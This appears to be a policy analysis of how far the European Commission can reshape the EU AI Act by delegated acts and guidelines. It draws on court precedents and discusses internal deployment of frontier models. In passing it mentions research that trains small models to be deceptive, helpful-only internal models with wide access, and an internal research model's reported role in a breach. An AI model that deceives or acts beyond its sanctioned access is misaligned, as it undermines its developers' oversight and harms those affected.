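The Commission has used delegated acts to change the focus of at least two other EU laws. It activated cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment, and it opened the EU's list of sustainable investments to gas and nuclear power. EU courts annulled two narrower acts, one on energy labels for vacuum cleaners and one classifying a white pigment as a suspected carcinogen. These four cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often delegated acts survive, but the reasons for each result help in judging what the Commission could do under the AI Act.

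| Parent law | Delegated act | Result | Time from adoption to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Equipment Directive, 2014 | October 2021: applies security, privacy and fraud requirements to connected devices | Requirements began to apply in August 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Taxonomy Regulation, 2020 | March 2022: admits some gas and nuclear activities | General Court upheld it in September 2025 | 3 years 6 months |
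| Energy Labelling Directive, 2010 | May 2013: sets energy labels for vacuum cleaners | General Court annulled it in November 2018 | 5 years 6 months |
| Regulation on classifying chemicals, 2008 | October 2019: classifies titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen | Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in August 2025 | 5 years 10 months |

The General Court is the lower of the two EU courts involved. Its judgments can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law.

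### Requirements waiting to be switched on

The Radio Equipment Directive covers products that communicate by radio, from phones to baby monitors. In 2014 Parliament and the Council included several requirements, in Article 3(3), that would apply only to the kinds of equipment the Commission chose by delegated act. These are known as "essential requirements" in EU product law, a term unrelated to the "essential elements" of a law, which a delegated act may not change.

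The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) applied three of them:

- Internet-connected equipment must not harm networks or misuse their resources.
- Internet-connected equipment must protect the personal data it processes, and so must toys, childcare equipment and wearables, even if they never go online.
- Internet-connected equipment that can transfer money must help prevent fraud.

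The Commission justified the act by citing unencrypted connections, default passwords and attackers who flood networks with traffic. It left out medical devices, and it exempted vehicles, aviation and road tolls from the privacy and fraud requirements, because other EU laws covered those risks.

Neither Parliament nor the Council vetoed the act, and there is no sign of a court challenge. The Commission first set a start date of 1 August 2024 and then postponed it by a year, according to a UK government document, *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*. The requirements began to apply more than eleven years after the legislature wrote them.

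The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) ends the three requirements on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. Parliament and the Council adopted that law in 2024, and it includes everything the three requirements cover. The earlier delegated act will have filled a gap of about 28 months until the broader law was ready.

This counts as redirection because manufacturers had to address risks that the directive had not previously required them to address. But the Commission only chose which products the duties would cover. The legislature had written the three duties, and the Commission could not have added a fourth.

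### Gas and nuclear power

The Taxonomy Regulation sets out when an investment counts as environmentally sustainable. The activity it funds must contribute substantially to an environmental objective, such as limiting climate change, without significantly harming the others. It must also meet technical criteria that the Commission sets by delegated act. Parliament and the Council ruled out electricity generated from solid fossil fuels, such as coal.

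Environmental campaigners protested against the Commission's decision to admit some gas and nuclear activities, and some commissioners dissented, according to SpaceDaily. In July 2022, 278 members of Parliament voted to veto the act and 328 voted against a veto. A veto needed 353 votes, a majority of all members at the time.

Austria sued that October, as reported in AFP's *Austria challenges EU 'green' nuclear label in court* (2022). Luxembourg supported Austria, while nine countries, including France and Poland, supported the Commission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025). One of Austria's arguments, summarised by Climate Case Chart (2022), was that only the legislature could decide whether to include nuclear power.

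The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument in *Autriche c. Commission* (2025). It held that the essential elements of the law, which Article 290 reserves for the legislature, were its environmental objectives, the general conditions for sustainability, and the requirements that the technical criteria had to meet. Parliament and the Council had set these themselves. They had excluded only one technology, so the Commission could decide whether nuclear power qualified. Austria also pointed out that member states disagreed sharply about nuclear power, but the judges considered this irrelevant because a controversial question is not necessarily an essential one.

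The judges also rejected Austria's scientific objections. The Commission had relied on several expert bodies, including its Joint Research Centre, and the judges held that disagreement in the scientific literature is not enough to overturn the Commission's analysis. They dismissed Austria's arguments about droughts and climate hazards as too speculative.

The renewable energy federation EREF (2025) called the judgment a "blank cheque for gas and nuclear" and objected that it gives the Commission broad freedom to take politically sensitive measures by delegated act. That description fits this law, but the freedom came from the law's unusually open mandate. Austria decided to appeal in November 2025, according to Brussels Signal's *Austria appeals to EU’s top court to drop ‘sustainable’ label* (2025). As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled, so the precedent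 is not yet secure.

### Testing a vacuum cleaner with no dust in it

The Energy Labelling Directive required labels to inform buyers about a product's energy consumption "during use". For vacuum cleaners, the Commission chose a test with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, objected that a machine's performance can change as it fills with dust, so the label would mislead buyers.

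Dyson lost its first case. The General Court of the European Union treated the complaint as a dispute about test methods and found that the company had not shown that more reliable tests existed (*Dyson’s action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling*, 2015).

In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had misunderstood Dyson's argument. Dyson had claimed that the Commission chose a poor test and also that it lacked the power to choose one that ignored actual use. The Court of Justice agreed that informing buyers about energy consumption during use was an essential objective of the directive and a political choice by the legislature. It sent the case back to the General Court, which annulled the act in *Dyson v Commission* (2018).

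The Commission had defended testing with an empty container by arguing that only this test gave comparable results in different laboratories. A lawful method had to both use a container filled to some level and produce scientifically valid results. Because its method failed the first condition, the judges did not need to decide whether the Commission's claim about comparable results was true.

The judges annulled the whole act because everything on the label depended on the test. By then the labels had been compulsory for more than four years.

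### A white pigment and its density

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys. France's health and safety agency proposed in 2016 that the EU classify it as carcinogenic when inhaled. The following year, the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency concluded that classifying it as a suspected carcinogen was justified. The Commission followed that advice for powders containing at least 1% of very fine particles.

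Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment challenged the classification, and the General Court annulled it in November 2022. The court found that the Commission had made a manifest error in assessing the reliability of a study on which the classification depended. One problem was that the committee had not properly accounted for the particles' tendency to clump together, which affects the density scientists should use to interpret the study.

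France and the Commission appealed, accusing the General Court of exceeding its proper role, according to *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025). Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*.

The Court of Justice partly agreed with them but upheld the annulment. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), judges may not decide which density value is right, since that is a scientific question, but they may check whether the experts considered every relevant factor. The committee had not.

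The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, calls this contradictory and expects it to encourage more challenges from industry. The distinction makes sense in principle but is small in practice, because a company with good scientists can usually find some factor that an expert committee overlooked and argue that it was relevant.

### Why two acts survived and two fell

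EU courts decide questions of law for themselves, but overturn a complex technical assessment only if the challenger's evidence makes it implausible, as the General Court explained in the nuclear judgment. Dyson won after the Court of Justice treated its complaint as a legal question rather than a scientific one. A company challenging an act under the AI Act would probably try to present its complaint as a legal question too.

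The precedents suggest four tests for a new delegated act:

1. Purpose: does the parent law already pursue the aim? The radio directive mentioned privacy and fraud. The vacuum cleaner test worked against the directive's stated aim.
2. Mandate: does the wording allow this particular step? The taxonomy law let the Commission write criteria for almost any activity.
3. Evidence: did the Commission and its experts consider all the relevant factors? For titanium dioxide, they did not.
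4. Veto: can opponents reach the high majority they need in Parliament or the Council? Opponents of the gas and nuclear act could not, despite years of argument.

Courts can read the Commission's powers strictly. The Commission could set emission benchmarks for industrial plants in the EU's carbon market, but it then sent Germany a binding decision identifying the plants that exceeded them. Two chemical companies sued, and on 2 December 2026 the General Court annulled the decision as it applied to their plants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Kostenlose Zuteilung von Treibhausgasemissionszertifikaten (2026–2030)* (2026). The law did not expressly let the Commission identify individual plants, and the judges saw no need for an implied power because national authorities could identify them. The decision was not a delegated act, but the Commission would face the same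 problem if it tried to derive one power under the AI Act from another.

Under the precautionary principle, as the General Court described it in the nuclear case, EU institutions may act against a risk to health or safety before anyone has fully proved it or suffered harm. They need a scientific assessment by experts, and a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Controlled tests showing that a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work could therefore meet the evidence test, even if no attack has happened. But the principle applies only within the powers an institution already has.

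### A capability-based threshold

If the Commission kept the compute threshold and added benchmarks under Article 51(3), any general-purpose model that matched the leading models on virology and hacking tests would count as having high-impact capabilities.

The radio equipment act is the closest precedent because the duties for systemic-risk models also already exist, and the Commission would only help decide which models they apply to. Article 51 expressly provides for benchmarks, so a delegated act on them would have a recognised purpose and at least part of a mandate. The analogy is imperfect because the Commission could choose among all kinds of radio equipment, whereas any AI benchmark must fit the legislature's comparison with the most advanced models.

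A court could treat that comparison as an essential element of the Act, as it treated "during use" in the Dyson case. If the Commission set a fixed pass mark and the best models moved well past it, a developer could argue that the Commission had disregarded that element. The Commission could not defend the fixed mark by proving that a moving one was impractical. Tying the mark to the current leading models' scores and updating it often would be safer.

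The titanium dioxide case affects how the Commission should choose the tests. A model's score can depend on whether the questions leaked into its training data, what tools it had, and how long it could work on each problem. If the scientific panel recommended a test without considering one of these factors, a court could annul the Commission's act because of that omission.

The nuclear judgment would help the Commission answer the objection that choosing virology and hacking over discrimination is too political for a delegated act. It is less helpful on fundamental rights. Austria argued that including nuclear power interfered with companies' property and freedom to do business but offered no evidence, whereas an AI developer could document the cost of its new duties and the fines it risked. The Commission could answer that the legislature had imposed those duties, which would probably be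 enough.

A veto looks unlikely because France and Germany, which have pressed for a higher threshold, would need 18 other governments to join them to block the act in the Council. Of the three measures, this one has the best chance of surviving, provided the benchmark is updated as frontier models advance.

### Danger as a criterion for designation

For the second measure, suppose the Commission added an eighth criterion to Annex XIII for how severe and irreversible the harm from a model could be. The Commission could then more easily justify designating a dangerous model that had few users and was trained with little compute.

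The purpose is defensible, since the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health and safety, but the mandate is harder to defend. The legislature asked the Commission to write the technical criteria for sustainable investments. For the AI Act, it wrote the criteria in Annex XIII itself and allowed the Commission only to specify and update them. The nuclear judgment supports the view that detailed criteria need not be essential elements. That does not mean the Commission may add new ones, because a delegated act must also stay within the power that the law grants.

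The radio equipment act supports the same conclusion. The Commission could activate the privacy requirement because it was already in the directive, whereas severity is not in Annex XIII. Naming particular tests under the annex's existing criterion on benchmarks would be much closer to that precedent.

If the Commission wanted to try the new criterion anyway, it should put it in its own act, apart from the safer changes. The judges annulled the whole vacuum cleaner act because they could not separate the test from the label. They could probably separate a severity criterion from a list of tests, but using two acts would remove the doubt. Parliament or the Council could then also veto the criterion without blocking the other changes.

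The science would matter more at the next stage, when the Commission designates individual models. That resembles classifying a single substance as a suspected carcinogen, and a provider would examine the Commission's studies as closely as the pigment makers did. The lesson about overlooked factors still applies, although the analogy is imperfect because a developer may change its model during the case, while chemists can analyse a stable powder for years.

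### Research agents on the high-risk list

The third measure would use Article 7 to add an entry under the employment heading of Annex III for AI systems intended to carry out AI research with little human direction. The Commission might argue that these systems belong there because they do the work of employees.

This stretches the heading too far, because the uses under it are listed to protect workers and job applicants. What the heading means is a question of law that judges would decide for themselves, so even excellent evidence that automated AI research is dangerous would not help much.

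The nuclear case is a limited precedent. The Commission also added a disputed activity to a list, but the General Court upheld that act because the legislature had left the list open to every technology it did not exclude. Annex III is limited to eight areas, and the AI Act's research exclusion could keep many of these agents off the list anyway. For those agents, a better comparison is coal power, which the Commission could not have declared sustainable.

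A veto is also more plausible here than for a new benchmark, since many governments have already said they see no need to change the high-risk list. They might still not reach the required majority, and a court case could take years. As with the vacuum cleaner labels, an unlawful act can shape what companies do for a long time before a court strikes it down. But the Commission would be asking developers to build compliance systems around a rule that would probably not last, and any fines for breaking it could be overturned if the rule were struck down.

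In the Dyson case, the Commission argued that no reliable test with a filled container existed. The General Court replied that, if so, the Commission could have proposed amending the directive. The Commission can likewise ask Parliament and the Council for a power suited to the risk from research agents.

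## What can only new legislation change?

Only Parliament and the Council can change the AI Act's prohibitions, its definitions, the safety duties of model providers, the maximum fines and the exclusions from its scope. They would also have to create any power that the Act lacks, such as the power to require a licence for training a frontier model. It is unclear whether new legislation is needed to cover models that a company uses internally and never sells, because the Act may already cover them.

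### What the Commission can interpret but not rewrite

| What the legislature has fixed | Nearest thing the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Explain in guidelines what they cover |
| Definitions, including "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" (Article 3) | Explain in guidelines how it reads them |
| The eight area headings in Annex III | Add uses under an existing heading |
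| Safety duties for systemic-risk models (Article 55) | Set common rules for carrying them out, if it finds the Code inadequate |
| Maximum fines for model providers (Article 101) | Choose an amount up to the maximum |
| Exclusion of military, defence and national security uses (Article 2(3)) | Decide how strictly to read "exclusively" |
| Exclusions for scientific research and for work before release (Articles 2(6) and 2(8)) | Explain where research ends |

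The Act's definitions are probably the most important of these limits for catastrophic risk. The legislature could define systemic risk by how much harm a model might do, whether or not it matches the most advanced models. An older model would then stay in the strictest class for as long as it was dangerous, and the class could also include specialised biological models.

Changing the limits on fines would also require new legislation. Under Article 99, a company that breaks a prohibition, for example by selling a social-scoring system, can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. A provider that never checks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can be fined at most 3%. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.4 billion for the social-scoring system and €600 million for the unchecked model.

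Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a general-purpose model that a developer sells to both banks and armies is still subject to the Act. Even the legislature probably could not remove the national security part of this exclusion without a treaty change, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

### No licence and no general power to halt training

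The AI Act doesn't require a developer to get permission to train a model, however large. The developer must notify the Commission when the model passes the compute threshold, and a developer that has signed the Code must hold back a model whose risks it considers unacceptable.

A licensing law would have to specify who must apply, what evidence they can submit before there is a model to test, and who decides. The Court of Justice reserved political choices like these for the legislature in the border-patrol case. Most frontier developers train their models outside the EU, so the main penalty for training without a licence would probably be losing access to the EU market.

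The Commission could not order every developer to stop training above a certain size. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use, so after an evaluation the Commission could perhaps ask a provider to cut a training cluster off from the internet, but it would need evidence about a particular model.

### Models that never leave the company

AI researchers call it "internal deployment" when a developer lets its own staff or software use a model but gives nobody outside access. This can be temporary. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

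The Hugging Face breach made the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models more urgent. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the "broadest confirmed role" in the incident (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they have never released it.

The main argument for covering such models has four steps:

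1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. An internal agent is an AI system. A model can't run code or start experiments until its developer connects it to tools and gives it permissions.
3. Under *Recital 97*, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
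4. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The Commission has supported the last step. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early set of questions and answers, states that the exemption for internal processes applies only to models without systemic risk.

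Pistillo adds that leaving these models out would have odd results. The Act would still apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models, but not to those built on the general-purpose models most likely to pose systemic risk.

### The case against covering them

The text of Article 2 is the main obstacle. It covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could argue that the legislature left out "putting into service" on purpose. Apollo Research acknowledges this uncertainty in its summary of Pistillo's work.

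A recital can only help interpret an article, so Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption that recital 109 seems to offer. A developer could use the same argument against recital 97.

One reply is that the article is unclear, because a company that uses a model to run its business might be making it available for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. But "supply" normally involves a second party, and Pistillo accepts that treating a company's own use as supply would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

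The Act may also not reach a model that its developer uses only outside the EU. If a San Francisco developer lets engineers in its Dublin office log in to a new model, it is arguably putting a system into service for its own use in the EU. Pistillo thinks the Act might apply even if the Dublin staff only receive the system's output. The developer could avoid both arguments by keeping the model and its output from its European staff.

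The case for coverage is reasonably good for a systemic-risk model that staff in the EU use every day. The word "always" comes straight after the exemption for internal processes, and it is hard to see what the word adds if the exemption still applies to these models. The case is weak for a model that runs only in California and has no connection to an EU product.

### When does research end?

Even if the Act covers internal use in general, a developer could rely on the research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes a model or system only if the developer built it specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. Under Recital 25, product-oriented research is exempt only until the resulting system goes into service.

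The Act doesn't define scientific research or research aimed at developing a product. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, based on scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while research aimed at developing a product can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

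On this approach, training a small model to be deceptive to study deception would count as scientific research, but using an agent to improve the training of a developer's next commercial model would not. Most of a frontier developer's use of AI to automate AI research would then fall outside the exclusion.

Pistillo also gives reasons to doubt the comparison. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous project, yet it is scientific research, and EU data protection law has a broad concept of research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is no easier to apply as a criterion, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

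Article 2(8) separately excludes testing and development before a model goes into use. Pistillo reads this exclusion as covering work on a model but not the work the model later does for its developer. On this reading, training and testing a research agent would be exempt, but using it to help build its successor would not. In the Hugging Face case, it could therefore matter whether OpenAI was still testing its research model or had already put it to regular use.

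### What guidelines could settle

The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has said they will guide its enforcement. They already count some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Freshfields also lists internal processes among the Commission's examples, alongside others such as APIs and mobile apps.

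New guidelines could answer four questions:

- Does recital 97 bring in every systemic-risk model that a company uses internally?
- Is an internal model "essential" to a product if it writes the product's code or training data?
- How much use by staff in the EU is enough?
- At what point does testing become regular internal use?

The second question might matter most in practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. If an internal model writes most of the software behind a chatbot sold in the EU, it is hard to call that process inessential. The Commission could then bring many internal models under the Act even if a court rejected its reading of "always".

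Guidelines could not extend the AI Act to a model that has no connection with the EU, or remove the risk that a court would follow the wording of Article 2 instead of the guidelines. Parliament and the Council could deal with the second problem by adding "putting into service" to the article's text on general-purpose models. They would still have to justify the change under the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. A developer could object that a model nobody sells has little to do with that market.

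### Why it matters if companies hold back their best models

Pistillo notes that AI researchers generally expect the models developers use internally to be their most capable. If the Act covers only released models, a developer that finds a model too dangerous to sell could have fewer legal duties for it than for a safer one it sells. The developer could also keep using the dangerous model to write software and train new models.

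Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request. Employees may give these models access to company code, let them start training runs, or connect them to other AI systems. Customers and outside researchers can't report problems with these models because they have never seen them.

The Code of Practice closes part of this gap. Signatories must assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including before its release, so they can't ignore an internal model they intend to sell later. They must also describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate others, and how they plan to use other models to improve it over the next six months. Officials could therefore learn something about an unreleased model from the report on a released chatbot it helped build.

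Kwon and Casper find that the EU rules require detailed capability assessments only when a company releases a model. A company must reassess a model after a significant change, but it largely decides for itself which changes are significant. An internal model may change every week and never have a launch date.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, deals with the question more directly. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so they can't simply argue that the law doesn't cover models they haven't released. They must also submit a summary every quarter, but regulators don't receive the underlying test results, which is a weakness of the law.

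### The reviews in Article 112

Article 112 of the Act sets a timetable for reviewing it (European Union, 2024). The reviews require the Commission to consider whether to propose changes, but they do not change the Act themselves.

| Due | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to amend Annex III or the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | New or wider area headings, the transparency duties, and the system of supervision |
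| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked |

The yearly check covers the high-risk list and the prohibitions, which regulate AI systems and practices. It doesn't cover the compute threshold, the definition of systemic risk or the duties in Article 55. The Commission can review these at any time, but the Act does not specifically require it to do so until the general evaluation in 2029.

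Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative" method for judging risk levels. The method is meant to guide decisions on new high-risk uses, area headings, prohibitions and transparency duties. It could help with catastrophic risks if it gave proper weight to rare but severe harm, which the criteria for Annex III handle unevenly. The Act sets no deadline for the method and does not extend it to classifying models.

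The 2026 amendment did not change these dates, but it postponed the rules that the Commission has to evaluate. By August 2028 the duties for Annex III systems will have applied for only eight months, and those for regulated products will begin on the day the evaluation is due. The Commission will have much more evidence about the model rules, which it will have enforced for two years.

The report is due in 2029, about two months after the European elections and shortly before the current Commission's term ends. Any major proposal based on it would probably come from the next Commission.

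### How the 2026 amendment passed

The Commission can propose a change without waiting for a review. It proposed the 2026 amendment on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed it 231 days later, on 8 July 2026. According to the European Union's published text, Parliament settled its position on 16 June and the Council gave its approval on 29 June.

Governments received a revised draft on 18 February and had eight days, until 26 February, to send written comments, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Twenty-one member states sent comments. Germany described its views as preliminary, and Estonia was still working on its negotiating mandate.

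Spain proposed a new prohibition in Article 5 during the negotiations. Ireland supported a ban on AI systems that enable non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material, but asked for careful drafting. Slovenia supported Spain's efforts but worried about duplicating other EU laws. Belgium agreed with the aim, provided it did not delay the other changes. Finland opposed additions that could slow the process, and Denmark wanted longer deadlines to remain the main purpose.

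The ban became law anyway, which shows that the legislature can prohibit a dangerous use of AI within months. The ban had some advantages that a law on frontier models would lack. The harm already had identifiable victims, and the approaching start of the high-risk rules gave everyone a reason to finish.

The ban also does not control development. Under recital 12 of the amendment, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate such images. The safeguards they need before selling a system could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and detecting misuse. A similar ban on systems that help people make biological weapons would not cover a dangerous model that a company kept in-house.

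### What opening the Act can cost

The main purpose of the amendment was to make the Act easier to comply with, partly by postponing the high-risk rules. Some effects of the delay could outlast it. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in October 2027, before the new start date, can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until the company significantly changes the tool's design. Under the original timetable, the duties would have applied from the first sale.

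The legislature also weakened companies' duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge that staff need to use AI properly. The February draft would have replaced this duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage companies. The final text still requires companies to take measures that support AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level.

The legislature also kept or strengthened some protections. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, but required the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. It gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, and did not change the duties for systemic-risk models or the fines for their providers.

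A proposal to strengthen Chapter V could end up weakening it, because Parliament and the Council can amend what the Commission proposes. France and Germany have already pressed for a higher compute threshold. A proposal to license the largest training runs could lead to a bargain in which fewer models have any safety duties. The Commission can withdraw a proposal if the other institutions amend it in ways that defeat its purpose, but it might prefer a poor compromise to an embarrassing failure.

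The speed of the 2026 amendment is also a poor guide to how long such a law would take. If the Commission proposed one in January 2027 and the legislature moved as fast as in 2026, the law could be ready by about September 2027. At the pace of the original AI Act, it would not be ready until 2030, after a European election.

### Who wants a new law?

Two groups that advise the Commission, one on ethics and one on science, issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that regulation must evolve with the technology. They would let lower-risk uses develop faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for AI that is highly autonomous or hard to withdraw once in use.

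This supports changing the rules over time, but it is not a clear call for a new frontier AI law. The advisers' summary does not name a new act or a specific amendment, and it puts more emphasis on enforcing the existing law and warns against weakening it. The Commission could introduce much of the stronger testing the advisers want through the Code of Practice, but it could not make official approval a condition of release.

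Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for frontier models to develop at a controlled pace (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the EU could keep that pledge. The doubt is reasonable because the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a particular model but not set a pace for all developers.

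Virkkunen has focused on enforcement and an international agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with the problem. The EU has also backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 more governments, for an international safety monitoring body. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

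Many of the Commission's critics also want it to use the powers it has. The November open letter asked for full enforcement, and Uuk describes other criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement. EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin the same month, but they considered its dangers alongside plans to help European companies, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

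As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a new law on frontier AI, so governments have had no text to support or oppose. Finland and Denmark objected in March to additions to the amendment, but they might take a different view of a separate law on catastrophic risk.

Adding new powers through a separate law could still reopen the AI Act. Parliament and the Council could use that law to amend the Act, just as they used the 2026 amendment to change the EU's laws on aviation and machinery.
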